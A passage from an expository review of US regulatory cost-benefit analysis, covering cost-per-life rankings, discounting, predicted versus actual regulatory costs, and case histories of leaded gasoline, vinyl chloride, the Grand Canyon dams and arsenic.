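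Heinzerling's objection to how people used the figure is stronger. Graham cited the 60,000 lives to a Senate committee in 1999 as an argument for "a smarter regulatory system". Yet more than half of the gain came from medicine and only about 5% from controlling toxins. Moving money among the EPA's measures would have produced less than 2% of it. When Tengs reallocated spending among the 139 regulations alone, the gain was 117,000 life-years, or perhaps 11,000 lives at the same ratio. Parker likewise concludes in *Grading the Government* that the study's data do not support the claim that irrational regulation costs 60,000 lives a year.

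Heinzerling also found some measures listed more than once with very different costs. One estimate for controlling arsenic from glass factories was $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another was $51 million. The estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000. A twentyfold difference in estimated cost between two rules could therefore come entirely from how analysts made the estimates.

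### Deaths that come later

Discounting affects cancer rules much more than safety rules. A collapsible steering column can save a driver in the year someone buys the car, but Ackerman notes that cancers often appear 20 years or more after exposure. At Morrall's 10% rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts as preventing 0.15 of a death today, which makes the cost per death prevented almost seven times as high. Dividing the published cost by 1.10^t, where t is the delay in years, removes the discounting.

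Morrall's table does not include the delays, so the figures below assume a delay of either 20 or 30 years for every cancer rule and costs that fall at the time of exposure. The figures cover the 1986 asbestos standard and the median of the 14 cancer rules that agencies had adopted.

| Discount rate | Asbestos, 20-year delay | Asbestos, 30-year delay | Median cancer rule, 20-year delay | Median cancer rule, 30-year delay |
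|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as published | $89.3 million | $89.3 million | $27.1 million | $27.1 million |
| 3% | $24.0 million | $12.4 million | $7.3 million | $3.8 million |
| No discounting | $13.3 million | $5.1 million | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |

At a 10% discount rate, the asbestos standard cost more per death prevented than any estimate of willingness to pay that Morrall cited. Without discounting, its cost falls within the range of those estimates if the delay is 30 years, but not if it is 20. The median adopted safety rule cost $500,000 per death prevented. The median cancer rule cost 54 times as much in the published table, and three to eight times as much without discounting.

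In an earlier article on Morrall's table, Heinzerling argued for a discount rate of zero. According to Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, Morrall counted about 22 of the 44 rules as failing. Heinzerling reduced this to 11 by questioning his selection of rules, his changes to the agencies' estimates and his inclusion of rules that agencies had withdrawn or never adopted. Removing discounting reduced the number to two. Donohue agrees that 10% was too high but thinks some positive rate is necessary.

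In the original article, Morrall had defended discounting deaths. He argued that if analysts discounted costs but not deaths, they would prefer a rule that saved 100 lives ten years later to an equally costly one that saved 99 immediately. This is a fair objection to a rate of zero, but it does not support a rate as high as 10%.

Morrall returned to the subject in a 2003 article, which Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, cites as a defence of cost-benefit analysis with proposals for improving it. The complaint about rules that agencies never adopted can be partly answered from Morrall's original table, which gives the status of every rule. Without the proposed and rejected rules, costs per life saved still range from $100,000 to $132 million.

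Later official tables add little independent evidence. In 1992, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, published a ranking of 50 rules. According to OMB, costs ran from several hundred thousand to billions of dollars per life saved, but the underlying analyses dated from the 1970s and 1980s. A later table ranked only ten rules, from 1995 to 2000, by cost per year of life saved.

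Counting omitted benefits could narrow the gap further. Morrall gave some credit for avoided injuries and illnesses, treating 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as equal to one death. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life. Heinzerling notes that cancer is often the only deadly effect of a toxic chemical that analysts can quantify, so the tables can miss other deaths as well as nerve damage, reproductive harm and damage to wildlife. Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, considers such errors inherent in purely numerical scorecards and would abandon the scorecards altogether.

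### Costly rules and neglected harms

Some of the differences are too large to dismiss. The workplace arsenic standard cost about 300 times as much per death prevented as the drinking-water rule. Both prevented cancer, so if the delays were similar, discounting would raise both costs by about the same factor. The gap is also far larger than the twentyfold disagreement between analysts of the same measure, although unpriced benefits might account for some of it.

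A large difference in cost can still reflect a considered choice. Before the arsenic standard, exposed workers faced a 1.8 in 1,000 risk of death each year. The risk from drinking water was only 6 in a million, but it affected so many people that reducing it saved more lives. A government might reasonably pay more per life to protect the workers if it thinks nobody should face so high a risk at work. That reason cannot justify the ban on DES in cattle feed, which cost more per death prevented and addressed a risk of about 3 in 10 million. Defenders of the ban need another reason, such as a principle that food should contain no avoidable carcinogens, and would have to apply that principle to other foods.

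Morrall's table is a poor guide to neglected harms because it includes only dangers that an agency had already considered regulating. He did cite estimates by Richard Doll and Richard Peto that tobacco caused 30% of US cancer deaths and diet 35%, compared with about 4% from exposures at work and 2% from pollution. He wrote that regulators could do little about the largest causes for political or practical reasons.

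Tengs's list is more useful for this purpose. It includes cheap measures that many people were not receiving, such as sickle-cell screening, and a proposed safety standard for electric power workers that would have cost $59,000 per year of life saved but never took effect. Among the toxin controls, Heinzerling found only one large missed opportunity: helping homeowners reduce radon with loans or tax breaks. She objected that following this advice would turn environmental law into a programme for caulking basements. But in Sandman's comparison, people took radon much less seriously than nuclear waste.

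## Predicted and actual costs and benefits of regulations

The rankings of cost per life saved relied mostly on ex ante estimates, which are forecasts that agencies made before their rules took effect. Ex post estimates use data from after a rule takes effect. Comparing the two is the most direct test of whether analysts can predict a rule's effects, but ex post estimates are also partly guesswork. A factory may know what it spent on filters, but nobody can observe how much it would have polluted without the rule.

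### Costs below the forecast

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or inside its stated margin of error, according to their 1999 working paper of the same title.

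Regulations tend to cost less than governments expect, while stadiums and weapons tend to cost more. One likely reason for the difference is that a contractor and the agency hiring it both want a project to go ahead, so neither draws attention to a low estimate. Companies facing a new rule will complain if the agency's estimate is too low, but have much less reason to correct one that is too high.

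Companies also find cheaper ways to comply. Analysts expected the scrubbers that clean power plant exhaust to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. In another case, regulators expected a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows. Analysts may price only existing equipment because agencies often have to show that companies can comply with existing technology, not because the analysts are anchored to old figures.

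Innovation is only part of the explanation. For EPA and OSHA rules, agencies overestimated unit costs, such as the cost per ton of pollution removed, about as often as they underestimated them. Rules using economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception, with unit costs consistently below the forecast. Many errors in total cost arose because agencies had misjudged how much pollution their rules would remove.

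### Paying less and getting less

Harrington and colleagues imagine a rule for 100 plants that each emit 100 units of pollution a day. Each plant must cut its emissions to 25 units, at a forecast cost of $200,000. The table compares that forecast with three possible outcomes. The first and last outcomes are theirs, and the middle one applies the same arithmetic to a rule that half the plants ignore. The bottom row assumes that each unit removed is worth $4,000.

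| | Forecast | Equipment costs half as much | Half the plants ignore the rule | Plants already emitted only 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Units removed a day | 7,500 | 7,500 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 |
| Benefit minus cost | +$10 million | +$20 million | +$5 million | −$10 million |

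A rule can cost less than predicted because equipment was cheaper or because fewer plants complied, and the two causes affect its net benefit differently. Suppose an agency predicts that a rule will cost $100 million and produce $150 million in benefits, but it costs only $50 million. If equipment was half the expected price, the net benefit doubles from $50 million to $100 million. If only half the plants complied, the benefits also fall by half, and the net benefit is $25 million. A rule can also be a mistake when the cost forecast was right, if the plants were already so much cleaner than the agency thought that the benefits are smaller than the cost.

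Industry spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency had forecast, mainly because companies did not fully comply. For a vehicle inspection programme, the EPA slightly underestimated repair costs but greatly overestimated the reduction in emissions. Evidence that agencies overestimate costs is therefore a poor reason to assume that their rules have higher net benefits than predicted.

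A harm can also shrink without any rule. OSHA predicted that its 2000 ergonomics rule would reduce muscle and joint disorders among workers from about 647,000 to 517,000 after ten years. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, yet the number had fallen to about 435,000 by 2003, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. If the rule had stayed in place, analysts using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the entire fall to it.

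### Later comparisons

The budget office's 2005 report also reviewed 47 rules from 1976 to 1995. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), Simpson counts 40 with comparable cost figures, and these show much less of a pattern than the 28 rules did. The review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so it was not fully independent of their work. In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), Winston Harrington called a study of the total cost of regulation "deeply problematic" and considered the budget office's comparison only slightly less so.

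Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, brought together nine new case studies with 34 comparisons of predicted and actual results, 12 for costs and 22 for benefits or effectiveness. None of the 12 cost forecasts was within 25% of the later figure. Agencies overestimated costs in ten comparisons and underestimated them in two. They overestimated benefits or effectiveness in ten comparisons, underestimated them in six and were about right in six.

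The ten cost overestimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five concern efficiency standards for household appliances and four concern one loan fund for sewage treatment in four states. The appliance study also credited the standards with all the technological progress that the government had not foreseen, some of which would probably have happened without them.

Some comparisons of predicted and actual benefits were disappointing. A Food and Drug Administration rule required egg farmers to control a type of salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. Randall Lutter compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from types common in poultry but not eggs, before and after the rule, and found no detectable effect. By contrast, a rule for paper mills reduced chloroform by almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted, although it reduced some other pollutants by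 only about half as much as predicted.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and asked why forecasts go wrong. For ten of the rules, companies complied in ways the EPA had not expected. The agency thought most car factories would meet a limit on toxic paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to clean their exhaust, but the companies mostly changed the paint. It also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years, but they rebuilt about 6% of the engines. The authors could compare predicted and actual total costs for only three rules, and drew no general conclusion about bias in the forecasts.

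| Review | Cost comparisons | Forecast too high | Forecast too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues (2021) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the average ratio misleads

Reviewers often divide each predicted cost by the actual cost and average the results. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, points out that an average above one does not necessarily show that agencies exaggerate costs.

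Suppose an agency predicts that each of two rules will cost $100 million. One costs $50 million and the other $150 million, so the agency is exactly right about the total. The ratios of predicted to actual cost are

100/50 = 2 and 100/150 ≈ 0.67,

and their average is about 1.33. It looks as if the agency overestimates costs by a third. If the reviewer divides actual cost by predicted cost instead, the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average is exactly 1. The apparent bias arises because a very low actual cost can make the first ratio enormous, while a very high one can only bring it closer to zero.

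Counting how often agencies overestimate costs can also mislead. If an agency predicts that four rules will cost $100 million each, and three cost $70 million and one costs $190 million, it has overestimated three of the four costs but is again right about the total. Simpson thinks regulatory costs may well follow this pattern, with many rules costing less than predicted and a few costing far more.

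The renewable fuel standard could be one of those failures. Fuel companies complied using credits, whose price is an upper bound on the rule's effect on wholesale fuel prices. That price at times exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. But Simpson's explanation holds only if there are enough failures of that size to balance the overestimates. In the working paper by Harrington and colleagues, the two rules with underestimated total costs were both comparatively small.

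Simpson also tested for bias by regressing predicted costs on actual costs, using the 18 rules for which he could find suitable figures. If forecasts are unbiased, the slope should be 1 and the intercept 0. He got a slope of 0.948 and an intercept of −0.092, close enough to those values that chance could explain the difference. With only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch and only one from the EPA, the test could easily have missed a real bias.

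The errors in individual estimates are more worrying. The ratio of predicted to actual cost ranged from 0.2 to 11, and Simpson suspects that the problem with the estimates is not "that they are biased so much as that they are bad". The undelayed pollution limit, with a predicted cost of $1.2 billion and benefits of $2 billion, would fail a cost-benefit test if its actual cost were more than two-thirds above the prediction. At a ratio of 0.2, it would cost almost five times the predicted amount.

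### The Clean Air Act as a whole

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to work out what the entire Clean Air Act had cost and achieved. The agency's 1997 study modelled the economy from 1970 to 1990 twice, once with the Act and once with no controls beyond those already in place in 1970. It then estimated the differences in emissions, air quality, illness and death, and assigned them dollar values. *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I* (Freeman 2002) gives these results in 2000 dollars.

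| Year | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $468 billion | $18 billion |
| 1980 | $1,225 billion | $27 billion |
| 1990 | $1,644 billion | $34 billion |

About three-quarters of the benefits come from preventing early deaths linked to fine particles. The EPA valued each prevented death at $6.3 million, a figure based mostly on the wages of workers aged about 40, although many of the people at risk were over 70. The costs include direct spending by companies and governments but not the wider effects on labour and investment, which might add 25–35%.

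The no-regulation baseline is harder to defend. Particle emissions had been falling since 1950, but in the EPA's model they rise from 1970 if Congress does nothing. States might also have acted on their own as people became richer and more worried about pollution, although Freeman notes that laws leaving regulation to the states had achieved little by 1970. Freeman's earlier study assumed that emissions would have stayed at their 1970 level, and estimated benefits of only $57 billion in 1978, compared with costs of $44 billion. The different baseline explains part of the gap between this benefit estimate and the EPA's, but the EPA also used a higher value per death and newer evidence that particles are more deadly.

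Lutter and Belzer found the EPA's total implausible. The estimated benefits over the 20 years add up to $30 trillion with interest, roughly the net worth of all US households in 1990. Freeman, who served on the panel that reviewed the study, replies that the benefits equal about 20% of Americans' income over the period. Freeman thinks people might have paid that much to avoid the pollution in the EPA's baseline. This argument supports the value the EPA placed on cleaner air, but it doesn't defend the assumption that the air would otherwise have become so dirty.

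The Act as a whole would still pass a cost-benefit test if nine-tenths of its 1990 benefits would have happened anyway, because the remaining $164 billion would be almost five times the cost. The result is less certain for the amendments that Congress passed in 1990. Leaving aside protection of the ozone layer, the EPA forecast that their benefits would be four times their costs, but the low end of its range was below the costs.

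### Programmes that pass and fail

The total for the Act also hides large differences between its parts. Freeman reviewed the main federal environmental programmes separately and found that some, including the removal of lead from gasoline, were clear successes, while several seemed to cost more than they were worth. The table shows figures for some of the others in 2000 dollars.

| Programme | Evidence | Result |
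|---|---|---|
| Air pollution controls on factories and power plants, 1978 | benefits $56.5 billion, costs $23.8 billion | passes |
| Air pollution controls on vehicles, 1978 | benefits $0.8 billion, costs $20.1 billion | fails |
| Ten most cost-effective limits on carcinogens in drinking water | $2.9 million per cancer death avoided | passes |
| Remaining limits on carcinogens in drinking water | $127 million per cancer death avoided | fails |
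| Bans on uses of cancer-causing pesticides, 1975–89 | over $70 million per cancer case avoided | fails |
| Clean Water Act, 1990s | benefits $9.9 billion a year, costs $59.7 billion a year | probably fails |

Some of these conclusions depend on what researchers counted. The drinking-water figures include no illness other than cancer. The laws on pesticides and toxic chemicals may also have discouraged companies from developing dangerous products, but there would be no record of that benefit.

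The Clean Water Act is the most doubtful case. In one model, it increased the length of rivers clean enough for swimming by only 6.3%, and for fishing by 4.2%. The $9.9 billion is what people in towns and cities said they would pay for the improvement in rivers, and answers to such surveys often vary little with the size of the benefit. The figure leaves out lakes, coasts, toxic discharges and the value of cleaner water to public supplies. Those benefits would have to be worth about $50 billion a year for the Act to break even. That seems a lot, but nobody had measured them well enough to rule it out.

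Later work on sewage treatment shows that spending can improve water quality and still be poorly targeted. Morgenstern summarises a study of four states in which plants that received subsidised loans later discharged significantly cleaner water than plants that applied but received nothing. However, the loans had tended to go to plants that were already cleaner. The researchers could not estimate what the improvement was worth to people downstream.

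### What nobody has checked

In 2005 the Office of Management and Budget believed that nobody had gone back to check most of the 190 major rules with large effects on companies or on state and local governments that the White House had reviewed since 1981. The rules that economists study are not a random sample. Eight of the 25 in the working paper by Harrington and colleagues used market incentives, which are rare in regulation but popular with economists and easier to study because permits have prices. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 11 concerned a single programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits. Morgenstern tried to avoid this selection by examining entire classes of rules, but the data were not good enough.

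Researchers check predicted benefits much less often than predicted costs. Harrington's, Simpson's and Fraas's reviews concentrate on costs. Even Morgenstern's 22 comparisons of benefits mostly measure emissions or other physical results, so they cannot test the steps from cleaner air to fewer deaths and from fewer deaths to a dollar value. Those steps matter most for a thinly spread harm, because no hospital can identify the 200 people the pollution limit saved.

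The record of outcomes is almost useless for judging a measure against a rare catastrophe. A safety measure might remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 2 million people. Thirty years without an accident would be certain with the measure, but 99.7% likely without it. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 1,000, thirty years without an accident would still be 97% likely without the measure. Engineers can check what the measure cost and whether its parts work, and sometimes they can learn from near misses. But decades without an accident would barely help them tell whether the measure had been worth $2 billion, $20 billion or nothing.

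## Case histories: leaded gasoline, vinyl chloride, the Grand Canyon dams and arsenic

Checks of forecasts cover harms that someone had already tried to measure, while critics of cost-benefit analysis worry more about the earlier stage, when people suspect a harm but have few numbers. In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) examined three US environmental decisions that they regard as clear successes, and argued that a cost-benefit test would have given the wrong answer each time. Carlin (2005), an EPA economist who had worked on one of the three cases in the 1960s, replied in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*.

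### Lead before anyone had measured the damage

In the 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Fifteen workers died making it and hundreds fell ill. A federal committee had seven months to look for wider effects. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. For the next fifty years the manufacturers told their critics to prove the harm, while industry paid for most of the research.

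In 1970 Congress told the EPA to regulate fuel additives that endangered public health or damaged pollution controls on cars. Three years later the agency ordered large refineries to remove about 80% of the lead in their gasoline by 1979. It expected this to cost less than 0.1 cent per gallon, but admitted it had not quantified the benefits. A federal court upheld the rule in 1976, holding that the EPA could act on a risk without proof of past harm.

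Much of the evidence came after the 1973 rule. A national health survey from 1976 to 1980 happened to coincide with the first cuts, and found that children's blood lead fell as the lead in gasoline did. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked children's lead levels to lower IQ. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the rule therefore created the data that later analysts relied on. If the EPA had waited for a favourable analysis, they write, "we might still be waiting now".

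Carlin replies that analysts in 1973 could have assumed reasonable figures or described the benefits without numbers. This reply is somewhat persuasive because the cost was low. Americans burned roughly 100 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so 0.1 cent per gallon was $100 million, or about 50 cents per person. In a break-even analysis, an official would have had to decide whether reducing everyone's exposure to a known poison was worth 50 cents per person a year, and many would have said yes. But the EPA had conceded that the evidence on airborne lead was not conclusive, and an analyst who left out unproven effects would have reported a cost and no benefit.

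### The 1985 analysis

In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits, then backed down after a public outcry. The following year the EPA's new deputy head, Alvin Alm, asked the agency's economists to analyse much stricter limits. Their final report, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), supported cutting the limit from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.10 by January 1986. The economists expected the following effects in 1986.

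| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |

The benefits to children come from keeping 172,000 of them below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which the Centers for Disease Control recommended follow-up. For each child, the analysts counted about $900 in medical costs and $2,600 in remedial teaching. They put no value on preventing damage that treatment and teaching could not reverse, or on reducing lead in children already below the threshold.

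The blood-pressure figure covers hypertension in men aged 40 to 59, and heart attacks, strokes and deaths in white men of that age. Most of it comes from 5,160 avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA published these estimates but did not rely on them when it set the limit, because other scientists had not had time to review the studies.

The savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes were larger than the whole cost of the rule, so it would have passed a cost-benefit test even if lead had been harmless to people. This makes the case weaker evidence that analysis can get a neglected harm addressed, but it also makes the result more robust than Ackerman and colleagues suggest. They note that Randall Lutter later valued lead reduction by what parents spend on treatment to remove lead from children's blood, and concluded that the EPA had overstated the benefits by as much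 as eight times. Dividing the children's benefits by eight and leaving out the blood pressure benefits would still leave a net benefit of about $790 million.

EPA (1985) also reported that refiners were on course to use 67% more lead in 1988 than the agency had predicted in 1982, partly because drivers were putting leaded fuel in cars designed for unleaded.

### Vinyl chloride and the missing deaths

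Factories make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that three of its workers had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer with only 20 to 30 US cases a year. By October OSHA knew of at least 13 cases among vinyl chloride workers. It also knew that half of 200 mice had died in an eleven-month experiment that exposed them to 50 parts per million, a quarter of the average exposure allowed by the industry's own standard.

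OSHA set a limit of 1 part per million for vinyl chloride because the law required it to protect workers as far as was feasible. The agency did not know how the risk varied with the dose, and nobody had located about three-quarters of the most heavily exposed workers.

Ackerman and colleagues calculated how many deaths a year the limit would have had to prevent to pass a cost-benefit test. They took an advance estimate of $1 billion for converting the factories, spread it over ten years at 12% interest and allowed for running costs, which gave about $200 million a year. The cancer takes about 20 years to appear, so the required number of deaths is

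D = C × (1 + r)^20 / V

where C is the yearly cost, r the discount rate and V the value of a statistical life. The table uses two values in 1974 dollars. One is an EPA figure from the 1990s adjusted for inflation, and the other is the value Ford used in its Pinto analysis.

| Discount rate | Deaths a year at $1.81 million each | Deaths a year at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 110 | 1,000 |
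| 3% | 200 | 1,800 |
| 7% | 430 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 740 | 6,700 |

The industry had just over 7,000 workers. At Ford's value and a 10% rate, the limit would have had to save nearly all of them every year. Researchers later recorded 99 cases of the liver cancer from 1974 to 1982, an average of 11 a year.

Carlin objects that 12% is an excessive rate for costs and that the critics used different rates for benefits. But using 3% for both only lowers the required number from 200 deaths to about 140. Carlin accepts that OSHA might well have produced an unfavourable analysis. He argues that the agency could still have adopted the limit, knowing it was making an "economic leap of faith", because such analyses are almost always advisory.

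Both sides expect the vinyl chloride limit to look worthwhile in hindsight, but it is a close call if only liver cancer is counted. One study found that industry spent only about $20 million a year, a tenth of the forecast. If preventing a death is valued at $1.81 million, the limit had to prevent 11 deaths a year to justify that spending, or 20 with a 3% discount rate. To pass clearly, it needs credit for preventing other diseases, such as the brain and lung cancers that researchers later linked to vinyl chloride. Alternatively, the government might put a higher value on protecting these workers because they had not knowingly accepted the danger. American and European manufacturers had agreed to keep early animal results secret.

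### The price of a canyon

In 1963 the federal Bureau of Reclamation backed a plan for two dams on the Colorado River, just above and below Grand Canyon National Park. Sales of their electricity would help pay to carry water to central Arizona. The Bureau measured the benefit of each dam by the cost of generating the same power another way. With fossil-fuel plants as the alternative, the dams' benefits were 2.0 and 1.7 times their costs.

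Carlin and William Hoehn, then economists at the RAND Corporation, compared the dams with nuclear plants instead. In the final version of their analysis, the benefits were 0.76 times the costs for the Marble Canyon dam and 0.61 times for the Hualapai dam. Opponents publicised the analysis alongside the Sierra Club's campaign, and the dams' supporters lost in 1967.

Ackerman and colleagues call the RAND analysis "right for the wrong reasons", because nuclear plants turned out to cost far more than almost anyone had predicted. Construction made up at least two-thirds of the yearly cost of nuclear power in the RAND figures. If construction costs are k times the forecast, the dams' benefit-cost ratio therefore rises from R to roughly

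R × (1/3 + 2k/3).

Applying this formula to later nuclear costs, in 2003 dollars, gives the following ratios.

| Source of nuclear cost | Cost per kilowatt | Marble Canyon | Hualapai |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND forecast, 1967 | $665 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Forecasts from 1969–72 | $838 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Forecasts from 1973–74 | $1,538 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Plants completed from 1983 | $4,586 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The last row exaggerates the case for the dams, because at that price fossil-fuel plants would have been the cheaper alternative. But the same method would have favoured both dams within about seven years.

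Carlin answers that analysts have to use the prices of their day. In 1966 suppliers were offering to build complete nuclear plants at a fixed price, so they would have paid for any overrun. That is a good defence of the 1966 analysis, but it is less convincing for the 1967 revision, because suppliers had stopped making those offers by then.

Neither the Bureau nor RAND put any real value on the canyon itself, though protecting it was most opponents' reason for objecting to the dams. A rough break-even calculation could have included it. In 2003 dollars, the dams would have cost $4.27 billion to build, or at most about $6.4 billion including running costs. Even at the Bureau's higher benefit-cost ratio of 2.0, their net saving over fossil-fuel plants would have been at most $6.4 billion. Protecting the canyon would therefore have broken even at a single payment of no more than about $32 from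 each of the 200 million Americans of the time.

Surveys might not have shown whether people valued an undammed canyon at $32 per person or more. Ackerman and colleagues cite studies that asked similar questions about national parks and got answers that differed almost a hundredfold. But members of Congress could at least have debated whether the canyon was worth that much, instead of debating reactors.

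### Arsenic and the width of an honest range

In January 2001, just before President Clinton left office, the EPA cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. According to the Cato Institute's *Costly Benefit*, the agency estimated benefits of about $170 million a year and costs of about $200 million. *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, an outside analysis, estimated that costs would exceed benefits by $190 million a year, not $30 million. The Bush administration suspended the rule, infuriating many people, but later kept the new limit.

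Sunstein (2001), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, reworked the figures and found that reasonable assumptions could give from 5 to 112 lives saved a year, and benefits from $10 million to $1.2 billion. The paper's abstract gives a different range for the benefits, $0 to $560 million, and Sinden, in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, reports that a later book version gives yet another, $13 million to $3.4 billion.

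Two assumptions are enough to produce much of the spread. One is how dangerous arsenic is at low doses, which scientists have to infer from people exposed to much more of it. Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook in which models that fit the same evidence predict responses that differ 70,000-fold. The other is whether to discount cancers that appear decades later. Discounting at 7% reduces the value of preventing a death from $6.1 million to $1.1 million. Combining the lowest and highest estimates of lives saved with these two values gives the following yearly benefits.

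| Lives saved a year | Without discounting | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $31 million | $5.5 million |
| 112 | $683 million | $123 million |

The rule costs about $200 million, and its benefits exceed that in only one of the four cases. The EPA's own figures had made the benefits look only slightly smaller than the costs.

Sinden concludes that an analysis this indeterminate is worse than useless, because it makes a political choice look scientific and favours whoever can hire the economist with the best credentials. Sunstein agrees that the figures cannot settle the decision, but thinks they show why it is hard and where reasonable people might differ. Sunstein's view seems right if officials see the whole range. An official who saw only the figures of $170 million and $200 million would have overestimated how much the EPA knew.

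Some comparisons hold whatever the true risk from arsenic and whatever a life is worth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Arsenic and Old Politics* cites EPA estimates that the arsenic rule could add $326 a year to household bills in the smallest water systems but only about $20 in systems serving up to a million people. If both groups start with the same amount of arsenic, the rule buys about 16 times as much safety per dollar in the large systems. Sunstein wanted the EPA to be able to target the rule where it would do the most good, but the law required a uniform national standard.

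### Waiting for the numbers

Better science would have helped most with lead in 1973 and with arsenic. It would not have settled the vinyl chloride case, where the verdict can still depend on the discount rate and on how much consent matters. The canyon case shows a fault in how economists practised the method, since they compared ways of making electricity and left out what the dams would destroy. The critics' assumptions matter most for lead, where they assume that an analyst in 1973 would have counted unmeasured benefits as zero and that the EPA would have had to follow the result.

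If an agency must show net benefits before it acts, it will take longest to address the harms that nobody has studied. Analysis helped children exposed to lead only after a survey had measured the lead in their blood, 12 years after the first rule. Ackerman and colleagues similarly note that scientists did not know how deadly fine particles were until many years after Congress had passed the Clean Air Act.

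Carlin recommends investing in better data before deciding. That is sensible when research is quick and someone is willing to pay for it, but people remain exposed until it is finished. The companies that paid for most of the early research on lead had little reason to look for harm.

These cases cannot show how often analysis speeds up or delays protection. Ackerman and colleagues chose decisions that had turned out well, so any analysis unfavorable to one of them had to count as a mistake. Suppose regulators restrict 100 suspicious chemicals and 30 turn out to be dangerous. A historian who studies only those 30 will conclude that acting early was always right, and will miss the 70 unnecessary restrictions.

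Defenders of analysis choose their examples too. One of the EPA's economists recalled that the agency's leaders liked the lead case partly because it could show that their methods were not just a sophisticated way of saying no. In a review of 15 of its own analyses, now on its website, the EPA (2018) credits the largest gain, $6.7 billion, to the recommendation for stricter lead limits. Richard Morgenstern assembled 12 other case studies to show what the agency's economists had contributed. Ackerman and colleagues count only two in which cost-benefit analysis was crucial to the decision, both about lead. To estimate how often analysis helps, researchers would have to sample decisions without knowing how they turned out, and include proposals that agencies dropped.

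## Whether analysis changes what governments decide

The economist Scott Farrow studied 69 life-saving rules that US agencies had proposed between 1967 and 1991, including some that the government later rejected. The rejected rules would have cost only slightly more per death prevented than the others, although the gap should have been large if analysis screened out wasteful rules. The rules that survived were no cheaper per death prevented than the proposals had been. The cost also did not fall over time, even though presidents had required much more analysis since 1981.

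In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed Farrow's result and other research and found no evidence of "a significant general impact".

### Looking for an effect

Weak analysis may be part of the reason. Hahn and Tetlock cite a study of 74 environmental analyses from three administrations, in which 69% of the analyses gave no figures for net benefits. Researchers scored each analysis on a list of 76 items that a good one might include. The average score was 30.0 for analyses done before the end of 1990 and 30.5 for later ones.

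Hahn and Tetlock also looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put dollar values on most of the costs and benefits. Fourteen probably failed a cost-benefit test, with costs exceeding benefits by about $2.8 billion a year in total. The other 81 passed, but that does not show that analysis improved them. Agencies might have chosen the same rules anyway, or estimated the benefits generously.

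Hahn and Tetlock still want more analysis, partly because officials may drop a bad idea if they know that an economist will examine it. Farrow's data would miss this effect because they don't include rules that were never proposed. Analysis is also cheap, at roughly $720,000 per major rule by Hahn and Tetlock's estimate, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. One success as large as the 1985 recommendation on leaded gasoline would pay for about 90 years of analysis.

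*The triumph of regulatory politics* (Shapiro and Morrall, 2012) examined 109 major rules from 2000 to 2009 and found no relationship between the amount of information in a rule's analysis and the rule's net benefits. Shapiro and Morrall, who had both worked at OIRA, call this result disappointing. Morrall had also compiled the table of costs per life saved.

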